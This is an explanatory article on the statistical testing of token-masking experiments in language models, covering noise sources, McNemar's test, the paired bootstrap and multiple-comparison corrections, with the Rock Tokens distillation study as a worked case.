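# Statistical Testing of Token Ablation Claims When Many Tokens Are Screened

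## What a token ablation is and why screening many tokens causes trouble

In a token ablation, a researcher removes one token (a small unit of text), usually by preventing a language model from producing it, and measures how well the model does without it. If the model then solves fewer problems, the researcher has some reason to think that the token mattered. The experiment needs no retraining, so it is easy to repeat for hundreds of tokens. But a model's score also varies by chance, and among hundreds of tokens a few will coincide with a marked drop even if none of them matters. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* when they blocked 200 tokens, one at a time, in a model trained to solve mathematical problems.

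### Tokens, scores and masks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark or a line break. At each step the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. (Engineers call these scores logits.) A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, then its probability is

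p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. Because of the random draw, the same model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday.

To mask a token is to set its score to minus infinity at every step. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the model can never produce that token, and the remaining tokens gain its probability in proportion to what they already had. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) describe this procedure in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "So", "Thus" and "Hence", with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking "So"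 raises "Thus" to 0.73 and "Hence" to 0.27. The model can still begin its sentence with one of these words, which may explain why a mask does no harm.

Masking a token also doesn't necessarily block the whole word. The vocabulary usually holds several versions of a common word, with and without a capital or a leading space, and each is a separate token with its own score. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) searched the whole vocabulary for tokens containing "wait" or any other word they wanted to suppress, then removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". A longer word may not have a single token of its own. When a word is split into three tokens, Yu and colleagues mask only the third, and only when the first two have just appeared.

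Researchers ablate tokens because observing a model's output does not show what effect its words have. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "therefore" and "so" tend to accompany correct reasoning, while "wait" and "alternatively" often accompany incorrect reasoning. But a model may write "wait" because its reasoning is already going wrong, and the paper says that only interventions on individual tokens could show whether they play a causal role.

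The interventions have produced inconsistent results. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports that setting the probabilities of such "thinking tokens" to zero significantly reduced accuracy on mathematics, while suppressing other tokens had little effect. The paper concludes that thinking tokens are critical to reasoning. Wang and colleagues suppressed an overlapping list of words in the model QwQ-32B and tested it on three mathematics competitions. Accuracy rose by 4.25 percentage points on AMC 2023, fell by 2.00 on AIME 2024 and rose by 1.33 on AIME 2025. Yu and colleagues masked a broad set of reflective words in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school arithmetic.

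The models and word lists differ, so these results need not contradict one another. But some of the changes in accuracy are very small. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems five times, so a drop of two percentage points is three answers out of 150, a count we calculated from their figures. A theory of reasoning should not rest on a difference that small until we know how often three answers change by chance.

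### Deleting a token from a finished text

Ablation can also mean deleting a single occurrence of a token from a text the model has already written, rather than banning a token type, an item of the vocabulary, wherever the model might use it. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) start from a complete chain of reasoning. For each token, they compute how probable the remaining reasoning and the answer are under the model when that token is deleted. They permanently remove the token whose deletion lowers this probability least, then repeat the process on the shortened chain. The order of removal ranks the tokens. In school arithmetic problems, equations and mathematical symbols survived longest, while pronouns and other referring expressions were removed early. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) instead removes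 one token's internal contribution from the model's processing of the full chain and measures the effect on the computation of the answer.

Deleting a word and masking it can easily give different results. Suppose a model writes "So" before its last step. Deleting that "So" shows whether the answer depended on it in the original text. Masking "So" throughout forces the model to write a new solution, which may use "Thus" and otherwise continue exactly as before, or may take a different approach from the start. Masking "So" may therefore do no harm even if the original answer depended on it.

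The measurements also differ. When the text is held fixed, the model computes the probability of the answer directly, and repeating the computation gives the same number. With masking, the model generates new text by random sampling, and the result is usually a count of right and wrong answers. Masking is therefore a more natural way to test whether a model can do without a token, but its results depend more on chance.

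### One token and its p-value

A masking experiment measures the change in accuracy, Δ, which is accuracy with the token masked minus accuracy without masking. A negative Δ means that masking lowers accuracy.

Suppose we want to know whether a model needs the token "therefore". The model solves 75 of 100 problems normally and 67 with the token masked, so the change in accuracy is Δ = 0.67 − 0.75 = −0.08. Nine problems went from right to wrong, one went from wrong to right, and the other 90 had the same outcome both times.

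The null hypothesis is that the mask does not change the model's chance of a correct answer. If it is true, the ten changes are due to the random draws, and each was equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 22 of them are split nine to one or more extremely in either direction, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

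Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below it. Here the p-value is 0.021, so the fall counts as statistically significant. When a token has no effect, a test at the 0.05 level will still give a significant result about 5% of the time.

A p-value of 0.021 is calculated by assuming that the token is useless, so it does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that the token is useless. Calculating that chance would require knowing, among other things, how common useful tokens are among those the researcher tries. In a search through many unpromising tokens, useful ones may be very rare.

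### Two hundred tokens without any effect

A screen tests many candidate tokens in the same way to find the few that matter. Suppose a researcher screens 200 tokens, none of which has any effect, and each test has a 0.05 chance of a false finding. On average, the screen will produce 200 × 0.05 = 10 "significant" effects, all of them false. Dependence between the tests doesn't change this average, but it does affect the spread around it. If the results tend to move together, one screen may yield hardly any false findings and the next a great many.

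A reader cannot identify the false findings from their individual results. Each has a fairly large Δ and a p-value under 0.05, just as in the example with "therefore". The difference is the number of tokens tested, which a reader who sees only the successful ones cannot know.

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this study and reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, using a version with random weights that had learned nothing. The experiment took 300 sentences from film reviews and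 tested many combinations of network layer and direction of variation for a correlation with whether the review was favourable. Some combinations passed at p < 0.05. The experiment deliberately omitted a correction for multiple comparisons, and the paper notes that applying one removes the artefact.

Token screens can produce the same error. The false positives are also more tempting to believe than brain activity in a dead fish, because people can nearly always think of a reason why a word would matter.

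### The Rock Tokens study

Jiang and colleagues were studying distillation, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes as training a student model to match the output distribution of a teacher model. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, with about 30 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with 4 billion. The student first trained on 20,000 solutions written by the teacher. It then wrote its own solutions to a separate set of 10,000 problems, and training pushed its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. This second stage is called "on-policy" because the student learns from text it wrote itself.

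At each position, the loss is the log probability the student gave to the token it wrote, minus the log probability the teacher gave to the same token. It is large where the student writes a token the teacher would have been unlikely to write. Jiang and colleagues found tokens for which these disagreements did not fade with training, contrary to what one would expect, and named them Rock Tokens.

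To find them, they multiplied each token's average loss by its number of occurrences, so a common token with a moderate loss could outrank a rare one with a large loss. They also required the loss to be high both before and after the on-policy training, and to recur in similar contexts. The 100 highest-ranking tokens made up about 60% of the total disagreement between the models. Many are structural, such as mathematical delimiters, line breaks, digits, and openings like "So" and "Wait".

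Jiang and colleagues considered that a student might keep these habits because some of the tokens were "pillars" on which its reasoning depended. They also considered that some might be "stumbling blocks" whose removal would help. To find out, they masked tokens one at a time. They widened the list from 100 to 200 candidates to improve their chance of catching rare effects, accepting that the lower half was less reproducible across samples of text.

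Jiang and colleagues measured the student on two benchmarks, MATH-500 for the ability they had trained and IFEval as a control outside that ability. They estimated each accuracy by averaging over independent runs. MATH-500 consists of 500 mathematics problems, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes as selected uniformly at random from the test problems of a larger collection, MATH. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts, according to *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), with instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 400 words or to mention a keyword at least three times.

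A token counted as a Strong Pillar on a benchmark if accuracy fell by at least 0.01 (five problems on MATH-500) and a paired bootstrap test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The test redraws the benchmark's problems at random 10,000 times to see how much the difference in accuracy varies. A token that met the same conditions with a rise in accuracy instead of a fall was a Strong Stumbling Block, and all other tokens were neutral.

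| Benchmark | Accuracy without masking | Strong Pillars | Neutral | Strong Stumbling Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.750 | 7 | 193 | 0 |
| IFEval | 0.752 | 3 | 197 | 0 |

The seven tokens on MATH-500 were "certain", "Initialize", "strategic", "Do", "programs", "tech" and "arms". The three on IFEval were "-like", "tools" and "trade". No token appeared on both lists. Jiang and colleagues describe their pillars as content-bearing tokens at decision points. That description seems plausible for "strategic" or "Initialize", but it is harder to see how a decision in a mathematics problem would depend on "arms".

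Each token may have had two chances to qualify as a pillar. The main text defines a pillar by masking the token alone, but the appendix also admits a token if accuracy falls when all the candidates in the surrounding stretch of high-loss text are masked together. The census records one result per token and does not separate the two tests. If every candidate had two chances, the expected number of false findings on each benchmark would be between ten and twenty, rather than the ten that Jiang and colleagues use.

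Even ten is more than either seven or three. The number of pillars is therefore no evidence that any of them is real. It does not show that they are all false either, because a real effect would look the same in the table. The main text calls pillars "rare but vital", but the appendix reports that no single token remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. The argument there relies on all ten effects pointing in the same direction.

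That direction depends partly on the baseline, the accuracy without masking. The study reports one baseline for each benchmark, and every candidate's Δ is measured from it. If the MATH-500 baseline of 0.750 were a little too high by chance, all 200 accuracy changes on that benchmark would be a little too negative.

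## Testing the effect of one token

Suppose a researcher suspects, before collecting any data, that masking the token "therefore" affects a model's accuracy. She chooses the benchmark, the number of answers per problem and the statistical test in advance, then measures accuracy with and without the mask. Because she tests only one token, she needs no correction for the number of tests, and she uses her baseline in only one comparison. But if accuracy falls from 0.750 to 0.720, she still has to work out whether chance could have produced the fall.

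### Prediction noise and question noise

A benchmark score varies by chance for two reasons. Prediction noise is the variation between attempts at the same problem, which comes from drawing tokens at random. Question noise is the variation that comes from the choice of problems, since another 500 of the same kind might have been slightly easier or harder.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard result, the law of total variance. Let A be the model's score on a problem, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It depends on the problem x and on the random draws ε. Then

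Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

E_ε[A] is the model's average score over many attempts at one problem, which is its chance of solving that problem. Var_x(E_ε[A]) is the variance of this chance across problems, called the question noise. E_x(Var_ε[A]) is the variance between attempts at one problem, averaged over all problems, called the prediction noise. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has only question noise, while a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has only prediction noise. Both score about 50% and have a total variance of 0.25.

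A masking experiment measures a difference between two scores. If the model answers each of N problems K times in each condition, the variance of the measured accuracy change is

Var(Δ) = (Q + P/K) / N.

Here Q is the variance of the mask's true effect across problems, and P is the sum of the two conditions' prediction variances. The square root of Var(Δ) is the standard error, the typical size of the error in Δ. Q does not depend on how much the problems vary in difficulty. It is large when the mask does severe damage on some problems and none on the rest, and zero when the mask has no effect. Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only P/K, so reducing the contribution of Q requires more problems.

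### How large each kind of noise is

Wang collected millions of answers to individual benchmark questions and used them to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models. For MATH-500, the data include about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, enough to estimate the two kinds of noise separately. The plots show only pairs whose accuracies are within five standard errors of each other, because larger differences are clear without a test.

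Wang found that when two models answer the same problems once each, the variance of the difference between them is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. This equals the variance of a single model's score, and the variance of the difference would be about twice as large if the models were tested on separate sets of problems. For the Rock Tokens baseline on MATH-500, the variance is about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, from which we calculate a standard error of √(0.1875/500), or about 0.019.

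The rule follows from how difficulty varies across problems. For a given model, most problems are either easy or hopeless. The chances of solving each problem that Wang observed fit a U-shaped curve, the Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. If both conditions have the same chance u of solving a problem, the difference between one answer from each condition has variance 2u(1 − u), and the average of 2u(1 − u) over this curve is exactly p(1 − p).

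The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guess. It can also fail for distilled models, which tend to have a middling chance of success on more problems than other models of the same accuracy, and this increases prediction noise. The Rock Tokens student is a distilled model, so its standard error may be somewhat above 0.019.

On MATH-500, the standard error from question noise is typically less than half of the standard error from prediction noise. Variance is the square of standard error, so question noise typically makes up less than a fifth of the total variance. In the least favourable case within this range, question noise makes up 20% of the variance and prediction noise 80%. Averaging five answers per problem cuts the 80% to 16%, which reduces the total variance to 36% of its original value and the standard error to 60%. Even an unlimited number of answers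 would reduce the standard error only to about 45% of its original value.

Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and averaged five runs in their general evaluation. With five runs, the figures above give a standard error of about 0.012, which is consistent with their remark that their threshold of 0.01 is roughly equal to the sampling error.

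Masking may benefit even more from averaging, because it compares a model with a nearly identical version of itself. Wang's most similar comparison is between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, where question noise was about a sixth of prediction noise on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If a mask has no effect, Q is zero, and averaging five answers per problem reduces the standard error from 0.019 to about 0.009.

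An average of K answers still contains some prediction noise, which inflates the spread between problems. To estimate Q itself when K is small, a researcher must subtract P/K from that spread. Without this correction, Wang's estimates for a pair of models on MATH-500 were off by about 70% at five answers per problem.

Averaging can also make a trivial effect statistically significant. Wang imagines two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With enough answers, the difference would be significant, yet both models would score 100% if they answered each question many times and took the majority vote. A mask could likewise have a real effect that disappears when people use the model differently.

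Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always write its most probable token. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering correctly on a set of true-or-false questions range evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature zero is also a problem for masking, because a token that is never the model's first choice then cannot have any effect.

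### The same problems and the same random numbers

Both conditions must use the same problems, because otherwise a difference in scores may only mean that one set was easier. Miller shows that using the same N problems also lowers the variance of the difference by 2Cov/N, where Cov is the covariance between the two conditions' chances of success on each problem. A mask usually leaves most of these chances nearly unchanged, so the covariance is high.

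Wang calculates how much two models' scores must differ to reach p < 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them. The difference must be 11 percentage points if the researcher tests the models on separate sets of problems, or 8 points if both models get the same problems. With the same problems, averaging away most of the prediction noise lowers the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

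She can also pair the random draws. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran different models with the same random seed, so that neither got luckier draws. This pairing doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy, but it reduces the variance of the measured difference if the two models tend to succeed and fail together. They needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters at the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

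Sharing random numbers works particularly well for masking. In the sampler that Corvelo Benz and colleagues used, the software adds a separate random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. A mask removes one token and leaves the order of the others unchanged. When the masked and unmasked models share random numbers, they write identical text until the unmasked model picks the masked token. If the unmasked model's answer to a problem never contains that token, the masked model gives the same answer, and the problem adds no noise to the comparison.

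A mask therefore cannot change a model's true accuracy by more than the share of its normal answers that contain the token. For masking "arms" to lower accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.01, at least one normal answer in 100 would have to contain it. A researcher can count these answers before masking anything.

### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test is the standard test for right-or-wrong results on the same problems. Suppose the model answers each of 500 problems once in each condition, with these results:

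| | Right with mask | Wrong with mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without mask | 345 | 30 | 375 |
| Wrong without mask | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| Total | 360 | 140 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.72, so Δ = −0.03. The test uses only the 30 + 15 = 45 discordant problems, which the model solved in one condition but not the other. The remaining 455 had the same outcome in both conditions, so they provide no evidence about whether the mask helps or harms.

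Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set out the calculation. It is the coin-toss calculation from the earlier "therefore" example, now with 45 tosses instead of ten. The probability that exactly k of the 45 problems go from wrong to right is C(45, k)/2⁴⁵, where C(45, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of 45. We need the probability of 15 or fewer:

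[C(45, 0) + C(45, 1) + … + C(45, 15)] / 2⁴⁵.

The last term, C(45, 15), is 344,867,425,584, and all sixteen terms add up to 628,002,401,520. Dividing this sum by the denominator, 35,184,372,088,832, gives 0.0178. Doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.036.

The fall is therefore significant at the 0.05 level, although masking some other common word might have caused the same fall. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a one-sided p-value is appropriate when the question is one-sided. A researcher could therefore report 0.018 only if she had decided before seeing the result to test just for a fall.

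The exact test is conservative, and Fagerland and colleagues prefer the mid-p variant. It subtracts the probability of the observed split (0.0098 here) from the two-sided p-value, which gives 0.026.

The result depends heavily on the number of discordant problems. If 55 problems had gone from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, accuracy would still have fallen by 0.03, but p would be about 0.15. Wang's rule predicts about 94 discordant problems at this accuracy when the model samples its answers independently. A count as low as 45 is easier to obtain with shared random numbers.

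A similar imbalance among fewer cases is also weak evidence. *PriorProof* (2026) compares a measure of the novelty of formal proofs with a language model's judgement. Only the measure was right in 8 cases, and only the model was right in 15. This is nearly the same ratio as 15 to 30, but the exact test gives p = 0.210.

### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result for each problem in each condition. When the model answers every problem five times, the result is an average such as 3/5 or 4/5. The paired bootstrap can use these averages:

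1. For each problem, subtract the average score without the mask from the average score with it.
2. Average the 500 differences to get Δ.
3. Draw 500 problems at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Average the differences that belong to them.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these averages. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval for the effect.

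To get a p-value, the researcher can subtract Δ from all 500 differences before resampling, so that they average zero, as the null hypothesis requires. The p-value is then the share of resampled averages at least as far from zero as Δ. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, implements this method. It also has a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each problem's difference instead of redrawing the problems.

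In the worked example, the differences are −1 for 30 problems, +1 for 15 and 0 for the other 455. Their average is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.013, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.056 to −0.004. The p-value is about 0.025, close to the mid-p result. Wang shows algebraically that the bootstrap and McNemar's calculation nearly agree when there are many discordant problems and the net change is small. *PlotChain* (2026), a benchmark of 450 questions about engineering plots, uses both McNemar's exact test and a bootstrap that resamples questions.

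Step 3 has to draw whole problems, along with all their answers, rather than individual pairs from the 2,500 pairs of answers (five per problem). Five answers to one problem are not evidence from five different problems, and Miller warns against pooling them. If question noise is 20% of the variance of single answers, we calculate that pooling makes the standard error about a quarter too small.

Jiang and colleagues' description of their bootstrap leaves open how they combined several runs of the same problem.

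### These problems or problems of this kind

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set of similar questions). They need different error bars, and two models can differ significantly in one but not the other.

The bootstrap above resamples the problems, so its interval applies to the effect on problems of this kind and includes both question noise and any prediction noise left after averaging. To estimate the effect on these 500 problems alone, the researcher should keep every problem and resample only the answers within each one. The variance is then P/(KN), without Q, and she can make it as small as she likes by sampling more answers.

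McNemar's test with one sampled answer per problem works whether the 500 problems are all that matter or are a random sample from a larger collection. The coin tosses represent the randomness in the model's answers and, in the second case, also the randomness in which problems were drawn. The calculation is the same, but for a fixed set of problems its p-values tend to be slightly too large when the mask helps on some problems and harms on others.

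If the model's output at temperature zero is fully repeatable and it gets 15 fewer answers right with the mask, the mask has lowered accuracy on these problems by 0.03, and no test is needed to show this. The p-value is then evidence only about whether the mask lowers accuracy on other problems of the same kind.

The wider question is the relevant one for most claims about tokens. Someone who calls a token a pillar of mathematical reasoning is making a claim that extends beyond the 500 problems in MATH-500. Those problems are a random sample of the MATH test problems, so an interval that includes question noise applies to that larger set, but not necessarily to other kinds of mathematics.

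### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two accuracies can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Many papers print these intervals, and readers often take overlap to mean that there is no difference. In the worked example, McNemar's test gives p = 0.036, although the interval is 0.712 to 0.788 without the mask and 0.681 to 0.759 with it. These intervals overlap over more than half their length, and each contains the accuracy measured in the other condition.

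Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the measurements are independent. Errors in independent measurements partly cancel, so the standard error of their difference is smaller than the sum of their standard errors. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the difference has p = 0.03. When two independent intervals of equal width just touch, p is already about 0.006. Treating overlap as a sign of no significant difference is still common enough that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists it among the errors ecologists should avoid.

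Comparing separate intervals works even worse when both conditions use the same problems, because the intervals include the variation in difficulty that pairing removes. Ignoring the pairing in the worked example would raise the standard error of the difference from 0.013 to 0.028 and give p = 0.28. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports individual scores with an uncertainty of ±15 to 25 percentage points. Intervals that wide overlap even when two scores are 24 points apart, but the paired test for a difference of that size gave p < 0.001.

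### Problems that come in groups

The tests so far assume that each problem provides separate evidence. But some benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in many languages, and others contain near-duplicates by accident. If a mask breaks the model's solution to one version of a problem, it will probably break the others too.

Suppose the 45 discordant problems in the example were really 15 problems, each in three reworded versions that always changed together. The mask would then have turned 10 distinct problems from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, and the exact test would give p = 0.30 instead of 0.036.

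Miller measured the effect of such groups, or clusters, on the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. The increase depends on how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, and not just on the number of questions per passage.

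For a paired comparison, Miller's formula amounts to

SE(Δ) = (1/N) √(Σ_c S_c²),

where S_c is the sum, over the problems in cluster c, of each problem's difference minus Δ. When the differences within a cluster have the same sign, they build up before the squaring and the standard error grows. When they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Wang's analysis does not include this correction, so the p(1 − p) rule can give error bars that are too narrow on a benchmark with clusters.

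The bootstrap changes only in step 3, which draws whole clusters instead of single problems. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of each question in two of the tests and resampled each question together with all its paraphrases. IFEval calls for the same caution because, if several prompts contain the same kind of instruction, a mask that prevents the model from following it can turn the answers to all of them from right to wrong at once.

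McNemar's test does not adjust for clusters. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* applies it to 635 rules individually, although it groups rules by scenario when computing bootstrap intervals. If rules from the same scenario tend to fail together, the McNemar p-values are too small. A researcher can avoid this by reducing each cluster to a single result before the test. *PriorProof* takes the majority result for each of 12 items that appeared three times, and checks that using only the first appearance gives the same p-value.

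## Bonferroni correction and the risk of any false finding

A p-value of 0.036 is some evidence of an effect if the researcher tested only the token "therefore". If she also tested 199 other tokens, it is hardly any evidence, because at least one token was almost certain to have a p-value that low by chance. She can allow for the other tests by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

The strictest corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in a family of tests. A family is the set of tests that the researcher corrects together, such as the tests of all 200 tokens on one benchmark. If no token has an effect and the tests are independent, each test at the 0.05 level has a 0.95 probability of producing no false finding. The probability that all 200 tests produce none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the family-wise error rate is above 99.99%.

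A useful correction must keep the risk of any false finding low no matter how many tokens have real effects, or which ones. Statisticians call this strong control. A method with weak control keeps the risk low only when no token has an effect. If even one token does, the risk of false claims about the others may be high.

### The union bound

The Bonferroni correction tests each of m hypotheses at the level α/m, where α is the family-wise error rate the researcher is willing to accept. For 200 tokens and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025.

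The proof takes one line. Suppose m₀ of the m tokens have no effect, and let Aᵢ be the event that the i-th of these gets a p-value of α/m or less. Each Aᵢ has a probability of at most α/m, so

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_m₀) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_m₀) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The first step is the union bound (Boole's inequality), under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If two events happen together, the sum counts that outcome twice, so overlap can only make the sum too large.

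The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent. Suppose all 200 tokens are useless and each test has exactly a 0.00025 chance of a false finding. If the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate is 4.9%. If they always give the same result, it is 0.025%, and if no two false findings can occur together, it is exactly 5%. Bonferroni keeps the rate at or below 5% in all of these cases, but it is much too strict when the tests are strongly correlated.

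A researcher can also multiply each p-value by m, cap the result at 1, and compare this adjusted p-value with 0.05. This leads to the same conclusions.

### Holm's step-down procedure

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a method that can detect more effects than the Bonferroni correction with the same guarantee and no further assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the tokens before it as significant.

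Here is the procedure for ten invented p-values, with α = 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for all of them.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | significant | significant |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0056 | 0.0189 | significant | significant |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0063 | 0.0416 | no | significant |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0071 | 0.0420 | no | significant |
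| 5 | 0.0094 | 0.0083 | 0.0564 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 | 0.0564 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0125 | 0.1640 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.1200 | 0.0167 | 0.3600 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.3800 | 0.0250 | 0.7600 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.7400 | 0.0500 | 0.7600 | no | no |

Seven of the p-values are below 0.05. Two remain significant after Bonferroni correction and four after Holm correction. The sixth-smallest p-value is below its own Holm threshold, but it is not significant because the procedure stops at the fifth, which is above its threshold.

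Holm's procedure adjusts 10 p-values by multiplying the smallest by 10, the next by 9, and so on, then raising any product that is lower than the one before it to match. Aickin and Gensler (1996) published this version in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* to promote the method. They called it "uniformly better" than Bonferroni's and suspected that researchers neglected it because earlier accounts described it in terms of rejected hypotheses rather than p-values.

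Holm's thresholds can rise without any loss of protection, and the proof again uses the union bound. Suppose m₀ of the m tokens have no effect. With probability at least 1 − α, all of their p-values are above α/m₀. In that case, consider the first token with no effect that the procedure reaches. Only tokens with real effects can have come before it, and there are at most m − m₀ of those, so at least m₀ tokens remain, including this one. The current threshold is therefore at most α/m₀, which is below the token's p-value, so the procedure stops without a false finding.

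Holm's procedure also rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects. Its lowest threshold is α/m, the same as Bonferroni's. If a p-value is below α/m, all smaller ones are too, so the procedure reaches it and rejects its hypothesis. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four hypotheses are true, four are badly wrong and two are moderately wrong. The probability of rejecting both moderately wrong hypotheses is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's procedure.

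The gain is much smaller in a long screen with few real effects. After ten findings among 200 tokens, Holm's threshold has risen only from 0.00025 to 0.05/190, or 0.00026. Holm's procedure also does not give narrower confidence intervals. A researcher who wants a 95% probability that every interval contains its true effect must still use Bonferroni intervals, which for 200 tokens have a confidence level of 99.975% each.

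### No Rock Token passes

Jiang and colleagues applied the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025 to each benchmark. The smallest p-value on MATH-500 was 0.0038 (0.76 after adjustment), for "certain", and the smallest on IFEval was 0.0016 (0.32 after adjustment), for "-like". No token met the threshold, so Holm's procedure also stops at its first step.

If 200 useless tokens are tested independently, the smallest p-value will be x or less with probability 1 − (1 − x)²⁰⁰. Chance alone would therefore produce a p-value of 0.0038 (that of "certain") or less in about 53% of such screens, and one of 0.0016 or less in about 27%.

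The Rock Tokens study measures every token's Δ from a shared baseline, so its tests are not independent. A method that accounts for this dependence can use a less strict threshold than Bonferroni correction does.

### Dunnett's comparison with one control

Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, dealt with the same arrangement in agriculture and drug testing. An earlier author had treated the comparisons as independent, which Dunnett pointed out was wrong because they all involve the same control. With N₀ observations of the control and N of each treatment, the correlation between any two comparisons is

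ρ = 1 / (N₀/N + 1).

The correlation is 1/2 when N₀ and N are equal. Dunnett used it to find the threshold, in standard errors, that the largest difference would exceed only 5% of the time if no treatment had an effect. He applied this threshold to every treatment.

Dunnett's test is usually a modest improvement over Bonferroni. For a one-sided test with nine treatments, one control, and four observations each, Holm reports a threshold of 2.54 standard errors for Dunnett's test and 2.71 for Bonferroni. A single comparison would need 1.70. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett’s Test* uses the example of a laboratory that compares several chemical compounds with one control. A token screen has the same structure.

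We applied Dunnett's method to a screen of 200 tokens, assuming that the baseline has as many runs as each mask, that the model samples its answers independently, and that the errors are roughly normal. The correlation between comparisons is then 1/2, and the threshold for each p-value is about 0.00056. This is more than twice Bonferroni's 0.00025, but the p-values for "certain" and "-like" are still above it.

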